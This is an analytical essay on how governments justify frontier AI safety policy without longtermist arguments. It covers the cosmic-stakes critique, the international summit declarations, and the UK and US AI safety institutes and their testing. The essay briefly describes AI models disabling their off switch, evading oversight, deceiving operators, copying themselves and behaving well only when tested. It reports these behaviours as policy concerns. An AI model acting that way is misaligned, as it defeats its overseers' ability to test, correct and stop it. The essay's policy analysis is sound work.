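# How governments justify frontier AI safety policy without appeal to the far future

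## The cosmic-stakes critique and the parts of a government justification

Since 2023, many national governments, the European Union and the US states of California and New York have adopted policies for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The policies range from joint declarations and executive orders to statutes and public institutes that test the models. They address very large-scale harms. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or an AI system might act outside its developer's or user's control when nobody can easily stop it, which is called loss of control.

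People disagree about why a government should act on such risks. Some philosophers have argued for AI safety on the grounds that trillions of people might live in the far future, centuries or more from now, perhaps spread through space or running as digital minds on computers. The cosmic-stakes critique is the objection that concern about AI catastrophe depends on this speculative vision. The scale is much smaller in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), where a catastrophic risk begins at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, a number that a single train crash can exceed, or at more than one billion dollars of damage.

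### Longtermism and its arithmetic

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form, which holds that those effects are the most important thing about what people do today. In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Thornley distinguishes an axiological version, about how good an action's results are, from a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by holding that nobody may violate the rights of living people for the sake of a better future.

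The argument starts from how long the future could be. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that humanity would have more than 200,000 years left even if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, add the moral premise that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, so a life in the year 50,000 counts for as much as a life now.

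The rest is an expected value calculation, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of £500 has an expected value of £5. Suppose that if humanity gets through this century, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10^17 people would live over that time. One thousandth of that is 10^14, or a hundred trillion expected people, even if every shorter future is counted as zero.

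A government could spend the same money on either of two programmes. A hospital programme would save 20,000 people for certain, while an AI safety programme would lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. Among the eight billion people now alive, the safety programme would save 8,000 expected lives, far fewer than the hospital programme. Counting future people, with no change in the assumptions about AI risk, adds a further hundred million expected lives to the safety programme's total, making it about 5,000 times the hospital programme's.

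That reversal attracts longtermists to the argument and alarms their critics. The argument is open to attack because it requires somebody to know that the programme lowers the risk by one in a million, rather than having no effect or raising it. MacAskill and colleagues address this worry, that nobody can predictably influence the distant future, as the first objection to their view.

### What the critics argue

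The best-known statement of the critique is a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once worked inside the longtermist movement. They group seven schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to technologically enhanced humans, superhuman AI and the settlement of space. Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, and effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

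Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like intellectual ability. They trace much of the motivation to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They draw on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four properties that they find across the seven schools: shared ancestry and membership, belief in coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence through wealthy supporters.

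The paper mainly criticizes the effort to build AGI, which is easy to miss when people cite it against AI regulation. Gebru and Torres object to safety talk because it lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability", in a passage that Jaiswal quotes. They also argue on engineering grounds that a system meant for every possible task has no defined scope, so nobody can design tests that show what it is fit to do. They want developers to build systems with a clear purpose instead. This is a fairly demanding case for AI safety that makes no appeal to future people.

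Torres's own June 2023 essay in Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, emphasizes the cosmic stakes. Torres cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who allows a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lifetimes. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects) by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point has the same expected value as saving 10^20 people. (The stated numbers multiply to more, about 10^30.) Torres infers from this reasoning that a longtermist should protect those future people even if that means neglecting or harming people now alive, but the essay offers much less evidence that anyone has made policy that way.

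AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, makes a more measured case. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future individuals matter and that long-term AI risks deserve attention, but they question the use of expected-value theory to assess those risks. They argue that the theory works best with probabilities that come from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas probabilities for AGI come from polls of experts about something that has never happened. An expected-value calculation treats a 1% probability the same way whether it was measured in repeated trials or reflects personal judgement.

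Müller and Spielkamp add that the method may favour risks with short, simple causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention. They concede that the suspected bias needs empirical study. They also overstate their case by writing of calculations across "infinite future generations", since longtermist estimates are usually finite, but a hundred trillion future people would still outweigh a hospital nearly as much as an infinite number would.

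Ozy Brennan objects to the TESCREAL label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan argues that the seven schools do not form a single creed, because many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, but argues that the real disagreement is about facts. In Brennan's view, someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who thinks it will not will worry more about climate change, whatever either believes about the distant future.

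### Dependence, origin and priority

Critics and defenders often argue about different things because the critique can involve three separate claims. The dependence claim is that the case for AI safety fails without cosmic stakes. The origin claim is that the policies come from people who hold the longtermist view. The priority claim is that the view draws attention and money away from harms that AI already does. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, insurers might lobby for a fire code to protect their profits, and the code might still prevent fires. Passing it might also take up a year that the city council needed for its water supply.

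The critics press hardest on priority. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", an influential paper about the dangers of large language models, replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "are real and present". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also associated the institute with a vision of colonising space and creating "trillions of digital people" (quoted in Axbom 2023). The statement combines a claim about priority with a claim about origin, and neither shows whether powerful models are dangerous.

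Evidence for the priority claim would have to come from budgets, staffing and legislative time. Müller and Spielkamp offer some, including job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in late August 2025, which showed fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. This evidence is thin because it covers only a few listings at two companies on particular days. It also concerns firms, and a government could spend its money differently. In the same note, Müller and Spielkamp call the companies' testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appropriate, so they do not regard every catastrophic risk as a distraction. The two agendas also do not always have to compete. "Stochastic Parrots" asks for transparency, which is the first word in the title of California's frontier-model statute.

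The origin claim needs a different kind of evidence, such as records of who funded whom and who took part in which discussions. Müller and Spielkamp point to a fellowship of Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of effective altruism, which placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. In Europe, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, became chair of a working group for the European Commission's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Such facts show that these people had access to policymaking, but not what they argued once they had it, and an expert on existential risk need not be a longtermist.

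The dependence claim is the one we can test most directly against official texts, because it is about reasons and governments write their reasons down. The test is to remove every future person from the argument and see whether a case remains. In the example above, 8,000 expected lives remain. Whether they justify the programme depends on its cost and on whether the one-in-a-million figure is reliable, and the objection to subjective probabilities still fully applies to that figure. Brennan replies that people who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100 and do not build their lives around one-in-a-billion chances, but this describes their belief without showing that it is well founded. An argument that drops the far future therefore avoids AlgorithmWatch's objection that vast numbers swamp present concerns, but still faces its objection about where the probabilities come from.

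### Extinction counted in two ways

Much of the confusion about whether a government's justification depends on the far future comes from the word "extinction", which covers both the death of everyone now alive and the absence of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

A disaster that kills 99% of humanity would kill 7.92 billion people, and one that kills everyone would kill 8 billion. The second is about 1% worse if only people now alive count. If future people also count, the last 80 million deaths account for nearly all the loss, because they also prevent the hundred trillion expected people in the earlier example from ever existing, whereas survivors of the first disaster might rebuild.

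Some writers on AI have the second loss in mind. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who founded the rationalist community, on how many people could acceptably die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky answered that enough people must survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He bases the limit on acceptable deaths on what a future civilisation needs.

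Other warnings depend only on the first loss. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) prints it in full. It calls for a global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI and puts that risk alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". It does not mention future generations, space or humanity's potential. Some signatories may well have been thinking of trillions of future people, but someone who cares about nobody beyond their own grandchildren could consistently sign it. Governments have prepared for pandemics and nuclear war for decades on behalf of the people they govern.

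### The five parts of an official text

A government's justification has more structure than a philosopher's because it has to connect a danger to a legal power and then to an action someone must take. Its five parts are the harm named, the people protected, the authority claimed, the trigger, and the duty imposed. In a dam safety law, for example, the harm is a flood, the people protected are the residents downstream, and the authority is the state's general power to protect public safety. The trigger is a dam above a certain height, and the duty is to have an engineer inspect it every few years.

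The harm named is the damage a government cites in the text as its reason for acting. It may be broad, such as "catastrophe" in a declaration, or it may have a threshold in deaths or money. A threshold sets only the minimum harm for official concern, so a law with a threshold of 50 casualties also covers a disaster that kills millions. But the low threshold shows that the legislature did not need the prospect of millions of deaths, let alone trillions of lost lives, to justify the law.

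The people protected may be a state's residents, consumers in a market, members of the armed forces or humanity as a whole. Many texts do not specify them, so readers have to infer who they are from the harm and the territory the law covers. This part of a justification bears most directly on the far future, because a justification that includes people born centuries from now has to include them here.

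Authority is the legal power a body relies on, and it affects the reasons given in the body's text. A body with power over trade has cause to write about markets even if its members are more worried about deaths, while signatories to a non-binding joint declaration are freer to speak about humanity at large. Stated reasons are therefore imperfect evidence of motive, but they still matter because officials and courts have to apply the text as written.

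The trigger is the fact that brings a company or a model within the rules, such as the amount of computation used in training, the company's revenue or an accident. It often differs from the harm. Legislators use computation, for example, because they can measure it before anything goes wrong, not because it is harmful in itself. The duty is what the rules then require, such as publishing a safety plan, testing a model or reporting an incident. The heavier the duty, the stronger the rest of the justification has to be. Publishing a document is a small burden for a large developer, so a modest probability of a modest disaster may be enough to justify requiring it, while a ban on training would need a much stronger justification.

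A text appeals to the far future if the people it is meant to protect include those who will not be born for centuries, or if it gives humanity's long-term potential as a reason to act. A clause directing regulators to weigh the interests of people in the year 3000 would meet the first condition, and a preamble about a civilisation that might one day fill the galaxy would meet the second.

The word "extinction" does not pass the test by itself, because an extinction would kill everyone now alive. Politicians commonly use "future generations" to mean children and grandchildren, who fall well short of the far future, so that phrase passes only where the text or its supporting analysis considers effects centuries away. "Long-term" may mean ten years in a budget and a billion in a philosophy paper, so its meaning has to be judged from the surrounding text. The test also cannot detect whether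 a legislator who votes for a 50-casualty threshold is privately motivated by the far future. That possibility falls under the origin claim, and the evidence for it is in funding records, staff lists and drafts.

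## The Bletchley Declaration and later international statements

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India and Kenya, which often disagree about how to govern technology. New Zealand joined a year later.

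### The declaration part by part

The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It sets no threshold in deaths or money, so catastrophe is the top of a range that begins at "serious". It attributes the danger to "potential intentional misuse" and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system does what people want it to do. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network would be misusing it. A control problem might be a model that is instructed to keep a service running and disables the switch its operators would use to stop it. "Issues of control" is a milder phrase than "loss of control", and it also covers failures that someone notices and fixes quickly.

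The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They treat disinformation a little differently, as an existing risk that frontier systems may amplify. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists all three as causes of particular concern, without this distinction.

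The signatories argue for acting now mostly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They say the risks arise partly from this lack of understanding, which makes the models' capabilities hard to predict. Because the technology is also changing quickly, they conclude that "deepening our understanding" is especially urgent. This is a good argument for research, which costs little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. The signatories never estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so AlgorithmWatch's complaint about invented probabilities does not apply here, but readers also get no guidance on how worried to be.

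It is harder to tell whom the Bletchley Declaration is meant to protect. Its signatories want AI to be safe "for the good of all" and mention areas of daily life where it is already used, such as housing, employment, education, health and justice. "All" could include people born thousands of years from now, but nothing else in the text suggests that it does.

The Bletchley Declaration has no legal force, so its signatories argue for cooperation on the grounds that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and countries therefore deal with them best together. The argument is reasonable, because a model trained in one country can help an attacker in another, but it would support a binding treaty at least as well as a summit.

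The closest thing to a trigger in the Bletchley Declaration is its definition of frontier AI. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could cause harm. The signatories give no method for measuring capability. Read literally, the definition compares models with the best of November 2023, so three years later it covers many that are no longer considered frontier. This would be a serious defect in a statute, but it matters little here because meeting the definition has no consequences for a developer.

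The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to little. They "resolve" to cooperate, support a network of scientific research and keep talking. They also plan to build a shared understanding of frontier risks and for each country to develop its own policies. Developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and the signatories "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text contains no budget, inspections or penalties, and its only target date is 2024, when the signatories hope to meet again. A government could therefore sign it and change nothing at home without breaking an enforceable promise.

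### The words that are missing

The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "existential", "extinction", "humanity", "generations", "superintelligence" or "long-term". It uses "future" once, in the phrase "future international AI Safety Summits". Some leaders used grander language in speeches and press comments around the event, but they did not put it in the text that all the leaders endorsed.

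The Bletchley Declaration makes no appeal to the far future, so the dependence claim fails for this document. The strongest evidence of a longer horizon is its references to sustainable development, which a UN commission defined in 1987 partly by the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. The signatories also endorse the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but governments set those goals for 2030, seven years after the summit. No sentence in the declaration would need to change if its concern excluded everyone born after 2100.

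The missing words are only weak evidence of what the drafters believed, though. They may have considered extinction far-fetched, or they may have considered it a real possibility but doubted that 29 delegations would sign a sentence about it. Ministers worried about a cyberattack on the power grid and ministers worried about human extinction could both, in good conscience, sign a statement that used the word "catastrophic".

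The declaration also gives the priority claim less support than one might expect from a safety summit. Before discussing frontier AI, the signatories list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, among other matters, and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But the agenda at the end is for "addressing frontier AI risk", which gives some support to critics who worry about which problems get the follow-up work.

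### Why states so different could sign

Countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in large part because it required little of them. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, usually where a commitment might become binding. For example, countries will "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The signatories also allow twice for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so no government had to accept another's model of regulation.

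The text also offers something to most of the governments that signed it. A US official could point to the "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and an Indian or Kenyan official to the passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China could welcome being included among the countries shaping AI policy, as well as the absence of language about democracy. These are inferences from the wording, since governments rarely publish their reasons for signing a communiqué, but none of these attractions requires a view about the distant future.

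Smaller groups met to discuss more specific subjects. On the summit's second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten technology companies to discuss testing models, according to the UK chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). China, India and Kenya were not among them. The same ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) at the leaders' session of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It includes a commitment to "protect and promote democratic values", which China would have found awkward. That wording alone cannot explain China's absence, because the group had already met without China six months earlier.

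### Seoul: from "catastrophic" to "severe"

Ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul the following day. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists India and Kenya as participants, but not China. Neither Seoul text repeats the word "catastrophic" from the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers write of "severe risks" instead, and they describe those risks much more specifically than the Bletchley signatories did.

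One danger the ministers identify is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They link this danger to existing law, namely the conventions banning those weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. This law gives them firmer authority than Bletchley's general case for cooperation. Governments accepted decades ago that they should stop private groups from getting nerve agents, and a model that helps such groups get them is a new route to a harm governments already had a duty to prevent.

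The ministers also describe a model that can, or tends to, "evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. These behaviours are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control", and a laboratory could test for them. The ministers admit that they need more empirical data. They plan to identify thresholds at which a risk becomes severe, and hope to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

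The Seoul statements also added innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The leaders call the three "inter-related goals", and the ministers use them as headings for their statement. Six of the ministers' thirteen substantive numbered paragraphs are about safety, and the rest cover matters such as access to computing resources for small firms, energy use, digital literacy and linguistic diversity.

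### Paris and New Delhi

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, and dealing with AI's effects on jobs and energy use. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but the statement has no counterpart to the Seoul passages on weapons and on AI evading oversight.

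The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The US delegation gave no comparable explanation, but Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Neither government objected that the statement gave too little weight to future people.

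India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States, the United Kingdom and China endorsed the declaration. Its guiding principle is a Sanskrit phrase that means "welfare for all, happiness of all". Secure and trustworthy AI is one of its seven themes, and most of the others concern spreading benefits, such as wider access to AI resources, skills, scientific use and economic growth. The commitments are voluntary, as they were at Bletchley.

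Between 2023 and 2026, the summits' focus moved from catastrophic risk toward present-day concerns. This counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe has pushed present-day concerns out of international discussion. Bletchley is also weak evidence of a lasting consensus on catastrophic risk, because the governments that signed in 2023 had turned most of their attention to other subjects within fifteen months.

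### The scientific report that Bletchley set in motion

The 2023 summit also led to a standing review of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and now called the International AI Safety Report. Ministers meeting in Seoul welcomed its interim version as a step towards a "shared evidence-based understanding" of frontier risks. Independent experts write the report, so its conclusions do not bind the governments that support it, and it does not recommend particular policies.

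The second full edition, published in February 2026, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests, and so pass them while still being dangerous.

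The writers do not settle how likely loss of control is. Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough, given its severity, to warrant preparation now. Policymakers therefore have an account of how control could fail and some evidence on the necessary abilities, but no agreed probability for estimating the expected harm. More data on what models do could narrow part of the disagreement. The judgement about the systems of February 2026 may also become outdated quickly. By September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) of a "growing number of incidents involving frontier AI systems".

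### The United States and China in 2026

Xiao addressed the odd lack of dialogue between the United States and China, which build most of those systems. Their officials had held one formal dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached up to that point. The Geneva talks ended after the change of government in Washington. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

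According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Global Times, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held a first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Xi was in the United States that week for a state visit, and each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.

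The American list has the same two commitments but uses a different name for the technology. Ben Berkowitz of Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model broke into an American bank, or an American model into a Chinese one, officials on both sides would have to decide at the time whether the incident justified using the channel.

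Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to the Russian version of China's official account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

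A day later, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement's scope inconsistently. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" and at another "major military actions", and later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that chooses its own target on a battlefield would violate the broad version but might comply with the narrow one if a general had ordered the operation.

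A written text would normally settle such a question, but Bessent cited none in the remarks Reuters reported. The sentence on AI in Xinhua's account of the meeting calls for human control in general and does not mention the armed forces. Efosa Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. Bessent said in the same interview that he wanted American laboratories to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

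## What national AI safety institutes are for

The governments at Bletchley agreed that they did not understand frontier models well enough, and that same week Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to do the research. These institutes are public laboratories for testing AI models. Their staff start with a harm that ministers worry about, look for something measurable that would make the harm more likely, test models for it, and pass the results to developers and ministers.

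Suppose ministers fear that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Testers won't ask volunteers to make one, but they can check whether the model answers difficult chemistry questions correctly and whether it refuses the dangerous ones. If it answers well and rarely refuses, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards before release, and a minister can tighten controls on the sale of certain chemicals. The weak point is using the model's answers to judge whether an amateur could make the agent, because someone with correct instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

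### The British mandate of 2023

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A government that first learns of a new AI capability when someone uses it to commit a crime has no policy ready for it. Ministers could also defend this mission without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, only had to point out that progress in AI had taken people by surprise, and she called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment".

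The government also gave three reasons for not leaving testing to the companies: developers had no common standard, outsiders could not verify their results, and only governments could run tests that depend on secret knowledge about national security. The last reason is the most convincing. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, a tester may need to know what past weapons programmes tried, and no government will give a company all of that information.

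Early tests were to cover four areas. The first was dual-use capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends, such as help with biology, chemistry or hacking. The second was societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The third was the safeguards on models, which testers would attack. The fourth was loss of control, where testers would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

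The institute is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe, and relies on companies to share information voluntarily. The government conceded that tests might not reveal everything a model can do. The duty falls on the government's own scientists, so a modest chance of serious harm is enough to justify it.

Two phrases come closer to the cosmic-stakes vision than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Donelan hoped to capture "the existential upsides of AI for future generations", and the introduction says that some experts fear a loss of control with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". The first is about benefits and gives no time span. The second resembles the definition of existential risk, but a permanent loss of control would also be very bad for everyone alive at the time. Neither phrase explains the institute's choice of tests. Donelan wanted to move the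 debate away from "the speculative and philosophical".

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The announcement is in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle sent Parliament a written statement and a letter ten days later.

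| | Founding paper, 2023 | Renaming, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | The UK and humanity | British citizens and those of allies |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | One of four areas for tests | The main subject, with defence scientists as partners |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | Fraud and child sexual abuse too, with a new team |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the societal impacts area | Outside the institute's focus |
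| Freedom of speech | Not one of the areas for tests | Outside the institute's focus |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for tests | A risk of tomorrow that ministers "cannot afford to ignore" |
| Research on safer AI | A core function | Missing from the announcement, but a new fund followed in July |
| Power over companies | None | None |

Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to accept for bias, because the founding paper listed it among the subjects for early tests, and in its first months the AI Safety Institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. The claim is more plausible for freedom of speech, which the government had never asked the institute to study. The closest subjects in 2023 were disinformation and effects on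 democracy.

The new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and one of its tasks is to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. AI is already used this way. The shift to security therefore moved attention from one group of present-day victims to another, so it is not a case of concern about distant catastrophe displacing work on current harm.

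Loss of control remained a concern after the change. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals. He admitted that nobody knew how large those risks were, but argued for preparing anyway because Britain was putting AI into its economy, its society and the critical infrastructure that keeps the country secure. These all matter to people now alive, and his reasoning leaves out the 2023 mission's reference to "humanity".

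Kyle (2025) also gave an evidence-based reason for the institute's next assignment in his letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months. Ministers had set up the institute partly to detect such trends. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and its mission now includes developing and testing ways to reduce risks.

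### The American institute becomes CAISI

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Its 2024 strategy had three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices, and supporting the institutions that work on them. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security.

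Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" excludes any danger that nobody can show in a test, however large its expected harm. Loss of control could still qualify, because testers can demonstrate that a model disables its own off switch, but Lutnick did not list it.

He also gave CAISI aims that have little to do with preventing injuries. It was to compare American models with those of "adversary" countries, look for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad, and help the United States dominate international standards. The last two aims protect American companies and, less directly, the workers and investors who depend on them.

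National security work had started earlier, though. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that the institute created under President Biden, with experts from agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. CAISI kept and expanded it. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, sees the renaming as a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. This is a fair description of the change in tone, but it overstates the break with the institute's earlier work.

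The centre can test unreleased models only because developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

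Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with weakened safeguards or none. Otherwise, a model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus might refuse to answer, and testers would not learn that it has this ability. Developers' agreements with CAISI also allow tests in classified settings. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to sign.

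CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

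That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

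The centre has published only a small part of its 40-odd evaluations. A developer may learn a great deal from an unpublished result, but voters and outside scientists cannot check it. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly overstated, because NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model from September 2026 and later guidance on handling incidents while companies train and test models.

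### What the tests measure

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the results of nine benchmarks, or standard tests, in five fields. The cyber benchmark has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model typically has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%. CAISI estimated from a sample of the challenges that DeepSeek's model would solve 32%.

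To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

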